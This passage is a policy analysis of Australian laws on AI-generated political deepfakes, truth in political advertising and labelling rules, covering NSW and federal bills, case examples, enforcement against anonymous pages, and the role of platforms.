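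| Victorian Liberals on the premier's naps | Uncertain. Whether he naps is a fact, but a joke may not present it as one | Breach, unless he really took the nap shown | Label needed if the scene looks real |
| Victorian Labor's Halloween advertisement | Probably no breach, unless viewers would take the threat for a real quotation | Breach, unless it is a cartoon | Probably no label needed if the horror scene is obviously fictional |
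| One Nation's montage | No breach from stereotypes alone, but a false factual claim could be one | No breach if the people are invented | Label needed if the people or events look real |
| Eric Abetz's nativity child | Probably a breach if it repeats the false claim about the school | No breach if the child is invented | Label needed if the child looks real |

The deepfake ban and the truth law apply to almost entirely different advertisements. Of the five, the ban covers the three that make fun of political leaders but not the two that show members of the public. The truth law probably covers only the nativity image, because only that one clearly depends on a false statement of fact.

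This is awkward for both sides of the NSW debate. Bill Browne used these examples on the morning of the petition debate to show why the state needs a truth law, but most of them could remain lawful under one. The Australia Institute's *Queensland deepfake underscores need for truth in political advertising laws* has the same weakness. Its main example, the video of Miles dancing, mocked him for posting a video of himself making a sandwich, and it is hard to find a false statement of fact in it. The government's deepfake offence would not cover the nativity image, even though that image supported a false story about a real school.

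People object to some AI advertisements, such as One Nation's montage, for reasons other than deception. A truthful label would not make a video less racist, and a human animator could have produced the same stereotypes. Laws against vilification are better suited to complaints about racism than election rules about truth or technology are.

### Invented people

AI makes it easy to create fake voters. Atkinson (2026), in *AI errors reveal fake 'vox pop' interviews*, describes a series of videos on a Facebook page called Land of Oz. In one, a fake reporter stops a fake passer-by, who says the prime minister is doing a good job. The videos deceived many Australian users.

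A deepfake ban does not apply to an AI-generated interview with an invented passer-by. A truth law may not apply either, because the passer-by's comment about the prime minister is an opinion. The interview is deceptive because it suggests that an ordinary Australian holds that opinion. Viewers who see twenty such interviews may conclude that the prime minister is popular.

A labelling rule fits this case best. If the page had to label the passer-by as AI-generated, the interview would lose most of its value as evidence of public opinion, although it would probably still influence some viewers.

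A truth law could also cover fake interviews. Consumer law prohibits businesses from publishing false testimonials, and the petitioners could ask for the same rule in elections. A party would then break the law by presenting an invented nurse as a real one, whether it used AI, an actor or a made-up quotation on a leaflet. The commission would only need to ask the party who the nurse was, which would avoid any argument about whether her opinion was reasonable.

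Other invented people make factual claims. *The AI avatars rallying Australians to their cause* (Jackson, 2025) describes an AI-generated woman who urged people to join anti-immigration marches. She was one of many such avatars in videos that spread claims of a "migrant invasion" and election rigging. A truth law could cover a false claim of rigging in an election advertisement, but a post promoting a march may not count as one. The law would also be harder to enforce if the people behind a page were anonymous or overseas.

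The definition of an advertisement matters for ordinary campaigning too. The Point's *Perfectly legal to lie* (2026) reports that researchers collected political advertising during the 2025 federal election and found that only 3% of the advertisements their participants received were paid content. Advertisers preferred posts that looked like ordinary users' posts. A rule on truth or AI that covered only paid advertisements would therefore miss most of this material. The NSW offences avoid that gap because their definition of electoral material includes unpaid posts.

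### Real people in altered scenes

Some fakes change a politician's surroundings rather than the politician. In April 2026, social media users shared a photograph of Jacinta Allan, then the Victorian premier, giving a press conference in front of Palestinian and rainbow flags. Driver (2026), in *Victorian Premier targeted with false flag disinformation*, reports that somebody had used AI to add the flags. Allan did give the press conference, so it is debatable whether the image shows her performing an act she did not perform. There is a further obstacle to applying the South Australian ban, because AI did not generate the whole photograph.

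A fake video from June raises a similar problem. It inserted a voter swearing at Allan into a genuine news report about her door-knocking (Banfield, 2026, *Premier's sweary doorstop confrontation is fake*). The invented act is mainly the voter's, although a prosecutor could argue that Allan never took part in that conversation. The offence would work better if it covered events that never happened as well as acts that a real person never performed.

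The NSW labelling offence mentions events and places, so it is more likely to apply to both fakes. A truth law might not apply to the flags, because it covers "a statement" and the picture conveys its message without words. A court could treat a doctored photograph as a statement that the scene was real, but campaigners should not have to guess whether it would. If NSW passes a truth law, it could solve this by defining "statement" to include claims conveyed by an image or recording.

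A deepfake ban leaves other gaps when the person depicted consents. Williams (2026), in *Right-wing candidate used fake AI portraits in council campaign*, found that a candidate in a Melbourne council by-election had used promotional portraits that detection software rated as very likely AI-generated or AI-edited. A ban would not help voters who mistook these portraits for ordinary photographs, because the candidate presumably approved them and a portrait barely shows a person doing anything.

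This matters somewhat. Rodrigo Praino, a politics professor, told Williams that physical attractiveness clearly improves candidates' electoral success, particularly when voters know little about them. But campaign photographers have always flattered politicians, and a modest label seems a sufficient response.

One Nation's ticket conditions raise a more serious question about consent. Dib reports that people who attended the Melbourne launch gave the party a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use their faces and voices in its political advertising. If the party later made a deepfake of one of them praising its policies, it might argue that the ticket conditions were written consent. A court could well decide that general permission to use someone's face and voice does not cover inventing a speech for them. Parliament could remove the doubt by requiring consent to the particular advertisement.

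### Jokes, demonstrations and humiliation

The deepfake ban has no defence for labelled material, so it could apply to political satire and to deepfakes made to warn about the technology. During the 2020 Queensland election, a deepfake showed Annastacia Palaszczuk, the Labor premier, talking about the state's "massive debt" and "huge unemployment". Its defenders called it satire because its makers had clearly marked it as a deepfake. In September 2024, Senator David Pocock made deepfakes of Anthony Albanese and Peter Dutton to show how easy it was and to argue for a ban. A similar demonstration using NSW politicians in the last week of a state campaign could be illegal, even if it was made to support the ban.

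Ethan Zhu, a student researcher at the Australian National University, told the ACT's election inquiry that parody and satire had a "genuine place" in campaigns and that banning generative AI completely would be a mistake. Zhu also warned that a realistic deepfake may be impossible to debunk until after the election. Using the labelling offence's reasonable-person test in the deepfake ban would meet both concerns.

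One good argument against narrowing the ban in this way is that a deepfake can humiliate a candidate even if everyone knows it is fake, particularly if it is sexual. Roth and Gotsis note that NSW criminal law covers sexually explicit deepfakes but not images that are sexualised without being explicit. They give the example of a media outlet that published a picture of Georgie Purcell, a Victorian MP, altered to show her with larger breasts and more revealing clothes.

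Section 189A is not well designed for that problem either. It applies for only about 20 days, and a still picture of someone with altered clothing may not show them performing any act. If Parliament wants to protect candidates from sexual humiliation, it should protect everyone, all year. That would leave the election offence to deal with deception.

### Deception without AI

Mark Fletcher, a doctoral researcher who gave evidence to the same inquiry, argued that legislators should not single out AI. People could already mislead voters with Photoshop, trick photography, look-alikes and voice mimics. Fenwicke reports that the Canberra Liberals used a mimic in 2024. Fletcher said that governments could "play whack-a-mole" with new techniques forever, or decide what "fundamental mischief" they wanted to prevent.

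Days after early voting opened in Victoria in November 2026, Labor faced accusations of using misleading how-to-vote cards aimed at Greens voters, according to The Queenslander's *‘Dirty tricks’* (2026). Whether or not the accusation was fair, a deepfake ban and an AI labelling rule would not cover a printed card. A truth law might not apply either if the objection is to the card's design. Existing rules on how-to-vote cards are better suited to such a complaint.

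The ACT government shares some of Fletcher's caution. Its attorney-general, Tara Cheyne, said in December 2025 that it had a "watching brief" on AI because new legislation could quickly be out of date. The South Australian ban illustrates her concern. Its test of whether AI generated an advertisement "wholly" made some sense when most fakes came straight from a generator, but makes less now that campaigners can combine real footage, human editing and AI in the same video.

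Fletcher argues persuasively about how to define the offence but understates what AI has changed. Without AI, a party that wants a convincing impersonation has to hire a look-alike and a film crew, and someone on the set may talk to a reporter. With AI, one volunteer can produce a dozen versions in an evening. A regulator therefore needs a rule it can apply quickly to fake recordings, and whether a recorded event happened is easier to decide than most questions a truth law raises.

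Parliament could ask that question about any realistic image or recording of a real person, whether it was made with AI, an actor or ordinary editing software. An offence drafted in this way would cover both the AI video of Helen Marsh announcing a hospital closure and the look-alike version, but not the giant teapot. Prosecutors would also not have to prove which software the campaign had used.

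NSW would still need a truth law to cover the leaflet about the hospital, since a rule about recordings can't cover a lie in print. It would also need to keep a labelling rule, or adopt a rule on false testimonials, to cover the invented nurse. AI-generated advertisements alone therefore give Parliament little reason to prefer its present deepfake offence to a general truth law, but they do give it a reason to supplement a general law with a quick, narrow rule on fake recordings.

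## Why there is no national law, and how far a state law reaches

NSW can make rules only for its own elections. Its residents will also vote in a federal election by 2028, and Commonwealth electoral law does not currently prohibit parties from publishing false claims about each other's policies or deepfakes of each other's leaders. The federal Labor government says it supports a truth in political advertising law. It introduced a bill in November 2024, let it lapse four months later and has not reintroduced it.

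Australia briefly had a national ban on untrue electoral advertising. Parliament of Australia's *Trust in the electoral system*, a chapter of a committee report, records that parliament introduced the ban in 1983 and repealed it the following year. Labor was in government both times, and changed its mind after a parliamentary committee concluded that legislation could not control political advertising.

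### Labor's 2024 bill

Don Farrell, the minister responsible for electoral law, spent much of 2024 negotiating an overhaul of political donations, campaign spending and possibly truth in advertising. *Government confirms no ban yet on AI deepfakes or false advertising* (Curtis, 2024) reported in September that he was holding out for a cross-party deal. Farrell said the planned legislation would not deal specifically with deepfakes. Senator David Pocock had just posted his demonstration deepfakes, in which Anthony Albanese and Peter Dutton appeared to back a full ban on gambling advertisements.

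In October, a Senate committee on AI recommended a "thorough review" of possible rules on political deepfakes. According to Roth and Gotsis, the options it listed included a ban during election periods and mandatory codes for AI developers and social media platforms. The committee wanted legislation before the election of the 49th Parliament. Voters elected the 48th in May 2025, so the recommendation effectively gave the government until about 2028.

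The government moved faster than that, at least on paper. On 18 November 2024 it introduced a bill with four main measures, which Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024) summarises. The bill would have:

- prohibited people from authorising certain election material that was "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", the phrase South Australia uses
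- required a statement on material that somebody had created or modified with digital technology, including AI
- set up an Electoral Communications Panel
- ended the ban on broadcasting election advertisements in the last three days of voting.

The last measure would have let parties keep advertising on television until the polls closed. It would presumably also have let them broadcast a late retraction. South Australia's commission complained in 2014 that parties could not do this.

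The deepfake clause was narrower than the offence NSW later adopted. It covered purportedly factual depictions of a candidate that were materially inaccurate and misleading, and applied mainly to material that somebody had paid to produce or distribute. It exempted material whose dominant purpose was satirical, academic, educative or artistic. The teapot video of Helen Marsh would therefore have been lawful in a federal campaign, as would most unpaid posts. A fake endorsement by a footballer who was not a candidate would also have been lawful, unless the general ban covered it.

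The maximum penalty of $330,000 was much higher than in NSW, but it was a civil penalty, so nobody could have gone to prison and the authorities would not have had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

Even if parliament had passed the bill at once, the ban on deepfakes would not have applied to the 2025 election. Brookes (2024), in *Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026*, reported that only the labelling rule could have started in time. Labor and the Coalition voted together against sending the government's electoral reforms to a committee.

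Farrell's donations and spending bill passed in February 2025 with Liberal votes, in a deal the Greens called "a fix". It raised public funding from under $3.50 a vote to about $5. Pittwater Online News (2025) reports that Farrell did not proceed with truth in advertising, saying there was not enough support for it.

A few weeks later, in its response to an inquiry into the 2022 election, the Australian Government (2025) agreed with the idea of truth laws, which it had just shelved, and said they would ensure that voters "can trust the information they receive during elections". AAP's *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned* quotes Pocock calling this "the height of hypocrisy". The bill lapsed without debate in the House of Representatives on 28 March, when the governor-general dissolved the House for the election.

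During the campaign, a reporter asked Albanese why he had given truth in advertising a lower priority than his deal with the Coalition. He said he would like "another crack" at it and that Labor had lacked Coalition support for a range of legislation. The Australia Institute replied that Labor did not need the Coalition's permission, and that Dutton had said such laws were "probably welcome". Dutton's remark fell short of a promise to vote for the bill, and since he lost his seat at the election, it is also a poor guide to what the Coalition would do now.

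### The crossbench bills

In July 2025, the federal independents Zali Steggall, Pocock and Kate Chaney reintroduced the government's proposal (Browne, 2025). *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (Parliament of Australia, 2025) describes Pocock's Senate version in the same words as the 2024 bill.

In November 2025 David Pocock tried a different approach with his "My Face, My Rights" bill. Pocock's *NEW BILL TO PROTECT IDENTITY IN DEEPFAKE FUTURE* (2025) explains that the bill would prohibit the use of AI-generated or digitally altered depictions of anyone's face or voice without their consent. It covers deepfakes in any context, so it would protect everyone, not only politicians, and would apply outside election periods too. The eSafety Commissioner, the federal online safety regulator, could order social media and hosting services to remove the material.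 The bill would not help with a false leaflet or with an AI-generated nurse who is not a real person.

Steggall's bill of June 2026 was her fifth attempt since 2021. Its main difference from the government's old bill is that it would create an independent Political Advertising Standards Board to enforce a code of conduct. The penalty for ignoring the board's orders could reach $300,000. George quotes Steggall as saying she wanted to stop false statements of fact and deceptive impersonation, but not satire or criticism.

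Steggall's bill would also require labels on AI-generated material. AAP's *Deepfakes and campaign disinformation in crosshairs* applied this rule to One Nation's "fire the liar" campaign, which attacked Albanese over broken promises on capital gains tax and had raised $4.7 million. A label would be needed on one of the campaign's AI images, which showed him looking at the Sydney Opera House with the slogan lit up on its sails. Steggall said campaigners could still call the prime minister a liar if they had evidence or presented the claim as opinion.

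| Bill | Introduced by | Main effect | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral Communications Bill, November 2024 | Labor government | Ban on misleading factual claims and deepfakes, plus labels | Lapsed in March 2025 |
| Electoral Communications Bill (No. 2), July 2025 | Pocock | Same as the 2024 bill | Before the Senate in November 2025 |
| My Face, My Rights Bill, November 2025 | Pocock | Removal of deepfakes made without consent, in any context | No debate by 21 April 2026 |
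| Voter Protections in Political Advertising Bill, June 2026 | Steggall | Standards board, accuracy code and AI labels | Introduced on 22 June 2026 |

Roth and Gotsis report the stage the My Face, My Rights bill has reached, and Australian Government Solicitor's *Last week in Parliament no. 202* (2026) gives the date of Steggall's bill. Labor has a large majority in the House of Representatives, so Steggall's bill cannot pass there without government support.

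Parliament's review of the 2025 election has not settled the matter either. According to the Southern Wire's *Electoral committee warns of 'assault on democracy'* (2026), the committee's interim report made 14 recommendations, mostly about behaviour at polling places but including tougher rules to show voters who was responsible for an advertisement. The committee left generative AI for a final report due in November 2026.

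### What the electoral commissioner wants

In 2024 Tom Rogers, then the AEC's commissioner, told the Senate's AI inquiry that all AI-generated election material should carry a clear warning, but he did not call for a blanket ban on the technology (AAP's *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads*).

His successor, Jeff Pope, told ABC radio in early 2025 that AI "didn't have a huge impact at all" on the many national elections of 2024. On 14 October 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI "amplifies and accelerates existing threats to electoral integrity", including foreign interference and threats against politicians. The two statements are compatible, because AI can make an election harder to protect without changing who wins.

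The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) describes how MPs tested the limits of the AEC's powers. Chaney asked about a deepfake of the prime minister handing a bag of cash to "someone dodgy", and another of him biting the head off a puppy. Pope said the AEC had no power to contain either. It could act on a deepfake of a senior government figure giving false instructions for filling in a ballot paper, because that misleads people about casting their votes.

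The NSW commission would be better able to act on an equivalent video of the premier, which would breach section 189A if it were election material published during the regulated period.

Pope suggested that the law could require labels on deepfakes, but warned that banning them entirely might breach the implied freedom of political communication. He did not want the AEC to be solely responsible. The more often parliament asks it to make judgements, he said, the greater the risk that people will challenge its impartiality. A year earlier he had told MPs that voters were the best judges of campaign material.

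Pope does want the commission to have more power of another kind, and suggested letting it take down posts that do not show who authorised them. During the 2025 campaign, the commission reviewed 2,736 social media posts and found 1,020 breaches of electoral law, AAP reported. An official can check for a missing name without deciding whether the post is true. Checking for a missing AI label is similar, provided that somebody can prove the use of AI. Pope's position is therefore consistent, but it would not stop false claims in posts that show who authorised them.

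### Why Labor has not acted

Albanese and Farrell both blamed a lack of support. The Senate numbers were tight in late 2024. Labor had 25 of the 76 senators and the Greens had 11, so a bill opposed by the Coalition needed at least three more votes. Pocock, Jacqui Lambie and Lidia Thorpe could have supplied them. They and Larissa Waters of the Greens had sponsored the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Fair and Transparent Elections) Bill 2024 (No. 2)* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), which would have prohibited misleading or deceptive electoral matter.

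Labor could not be sure of those votes. The senators' own bill combined the ban with stricter rules on donations and extra Senate seats for the ACT, and they might have demanded some of that in return. If even one of them had refused, Labor would have needed another vote from elsewhere. The government never tested their support, because it did not put its own bill to a vote.

The explanation became much weaker after the election, which gave Labor and the Greens a combined Senate majority from July 2025. Labor may still prefer to have the Coalition's support, because electoral rules last longer when both major parties accept them. That preference is reasonable, but it gives the Coalition a veto over a law that Labor says voters need.

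By June 2026 the government had a different explanation. AAP reported that it had abandoned its bill after citing the AEC's concern about the commission's own impartiality. That concern is a reason to give the decisions to another body, and Steggall designed her standards board for that purpose. She said she was "responding to the government's excuses". Labor's 2024 bill had also included a panel, so the idea was not new to ministers.

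Constitutional concerns explain less of the lack of a national law. Pope warned about a total ban on deepfakes, which Labor never proposed. Labor's bill covered only misleading depictions and excluded satire, and a law of that kind would probably survive a constitutional challenge. Farrell and Albanese did not mention the Constitution in the reasons they gave.

The remaining explanation is party interest. The Point's opinion piece *Changes to Australian election laws have a major party skew* (2026) argues that recent electoral changes are unfair and that politicians are often fully aware of what they are doing. This account fits the events of early 2025, when Labor and the Liberals found time to agree on a donations law that increased their public funding, but not on one that would have restricted their advertising.

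There is no direct evidence that either party blocked the truth law to protect its own advertisements. Labor's bill exempted satire, so it probably would not have affected the party's videos mocking Dutton. The independents also have their own interest, since opponents have published fakes portraying some of them as Greens MPs. The most likely explanation is that Labor liked the idea but was willing to give it up for a donations deal it wanted more. That explains February 2025, but not why the government has not acted since July 2025, even though it has had an easier path through the Senate and an alternative to using the AEC.

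### Victoria and Queensland

Without a national law, the other states have changed their election rules separately. Two of them passed major electoral reforms in 2026, but neither adopted a truth in political advertising law.

Victoria's upper house amended the Victorian Government's *Electoral Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) in March 2026, and the Parliament of Victoria (2026) debated a further electoral bill in June. Roth and Gotsis wrote in April that NSW and South Australia were the only Australian jurisdictions to have reformed their electoral laws to address deepfakes. Both major Victorian parties later used AI-generated advertisements in the campaign for the November election.

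Queensland's *Electoral Laws (Restoring Electoral Fairness) Amendment Act 2026* became law in February. The Point reports that the state's reforms require political advertisements to show who authorised them but do not outlaw false claims. David Crisafulli, now the Liberal National premier, promised during the 2024 campaign to consider a law on truth in political advertising, saying "heaven knows we need it". In October 2026, two years before the next state election, he said he would reconsider one.

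### State and federal campaigns

A federal truth law would not solve the problem that the NSW petitioners raised. Labor's bill and its successors would amend the rules only for federal elections and referendums, so a party could still print a false leaflet about a state hospital in a state campaign. NSW therefore has little to gain by waiting for such a law. Pocock's My Face, My Rights bill would also cover state campaigns, because it applies to a person's face and voice in any setting.

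The NSW offences do not cover federal campaigns, because they start with the writ for a state election. A NSW truth law would also apply only to state campaigns. If a party published a deepfake of Albanese during a federal campaign, section 189A would not apply, even if everyone who saw it lived in Sydney.

The boundary is harder to find when federal politicians appear in a state campaign. Suppose One Nation ran its Opera House image in NSW in early March 2027 while it had candidates in the state election. The image attacks the prime minister over a federal tax, but the NSW definition of electoral material includes anything capable of affecting a person's vote. A prosecutor could argue that the image would help One Nation's state candidates, and the party could reply that it was campaigning about the federal budget. A court might well side with the prosecutor if the advertisement also mentioned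 the state election, but the decision would be harder without that mention.

Voters often reward or punish a state party for what its federal colleagues do, so advertisers could easily avoid a NSW truth law that covered only claims about state policies. A better test would be whether the advertiser was seeking to influence the state vote, whatever the subject of the claim.

### Anonymous and foreign pages

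In September 2026, a Facebook page was posting fake videos of Australian politicians asking provocative questions in parliament. In one, a woman asked whether Australia should cancel drivers' licences after the age of 60. Neither she nor the man nodding beside her was a real politician, and nobody had asked the question in parliament. In *Fake parliament clips stir up concern over contentious policies*, Summers found dozens of similar clips from the same account, each ending with "What do you think about this?" Their subjects ranged from foreign ownership of homes to becoming a republic.

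The fakes contained visible errors. The woman stood in front of a green bench from the House of Representatives while her colleague sat on a red one from the Senate, and the lettering on a desk spelled "AUSTLIM". Many commenters still seemed to believe the fakes, including one who thought the speaker must be a young politician who did not drive.

The NSW deepfake offence would not cover these clips, because they show no real person. The labelling offence might cover them if the page posted them during the regulated period and a court accepted that they could influence a vote in the state election. A question about drivers' licences might meet that test, since states issue them, but a question about a republic probably would not.

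Even if the clips broke the law, the NSW Electoral Commission would still have to find the person responsible. Summers describes the operators only as "Facebook spammers". The commission would need the platform to identify the account holder, who might have given a false name. If the account holder lived overseas, the commission could not count on police or courts there to help enforce a NSW labelling rule. NSW criminal law can apply to someone outside the state whose actions have an effect in it, but that is of little use against a person who never comes to Australia and owns nothing in the country.

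Foreign involvement is a concern. Roth and Gotsis cite an ABC News report from March 2026 about foreign Facebook accounts that used an AI version of Pauline Hanson, the One Nation leader. They also note that some people run pages that publish political deepfakes for money, from advertising or from platforms that pay for popular posts. These operators may not care who wins. A $2,200 fine under the NSW labelling offence is unlikely to deter an operator NSW cannot find, but losing the income from the platform might.

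Other countries have therefore directed some of their rules at platforms. In Singapore, the official in charge of an election can order a social media service to remove unlawful election advertising, and a service that refuses commits an offence and can be fined up to S$1 million. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, the elections commissioner can issue a stop notice, with fines of up to $20,000 for each day the recipient ignores it. Unlike an order to a platform, a stop notice still depends on finding the person who is spreading the deepfake.

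NSW could try to copy Singapore, but a state has less room to do so than a national parliament. Federal online safety law overrides state laws that would make Australian hosting companies liable for content they did not know about. An order about one identified video would avoid part of that problem, because the company would then know about the video. A federal scheme would still be simpler, since platforms could follow one procedure nationwide.

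A state truth law could still be useful despite these limits. The parties, candidates and lobby groups that run most of a NSW campaign have names, offices and bank accounts, and they want to be on good terms with the electoral commission. Their leaflets and broadcast advertisements are well within a state's reach.

### What the platforms add

In Australia, platforms decide whether to remove most political deepfakes. The eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of serious online abuse, sexual images shared without consent, and illegal material such as extreme violence. A deepfake of a candidate announcing a hospital closure would not normally fit any of those categories.

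In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI in that year's elections. They promised, among other things, to help prevent and detect such material and to respond to it quickly. A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University found that some companies had given evidence of what they had done, but that vague reporting and "a lack of independent verification" made their progress hard to assess.

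Australia also has a voluntary industry code on misinformation. The federal communications regulator monitors it and reported in August 2025 that its signatories were generally using systems to detect and label AI-generated misinformation. That report covered 2024, before the last federal election. The dozens of parliament clips on one Facebook page suggest that such systems can be in place without catching much.

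European law relies less on voluntary action by the companies. The largest platforms must reduce the risks that their services pose to elections, for example by prominently labelling realistic fakes of people. A separate law requires AI developers to make their systems' output detectable as artificial. These duties apply to platforms and developers even when nobody can identify who posted a video, which is the situation where a NSW offence works least well.

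Detection software will not make up for gaps in the law by March 2027. A British government review in 2026 found that the technology was still at an early stage and that some developers claimed high accuracy without independent testing. People who want to deceive can also damage the invisible watermarks that some AI systems add to their output.

A candidate who appears in a fake video during the NSW campaign will probably need to complain to the platform and the electoral commission at the same time. The commission could improve this process without new legislation by asking each major platform, before the governor issues the writ, for a named contact and an agreed response time for urgent complaints, including on the final weekend.
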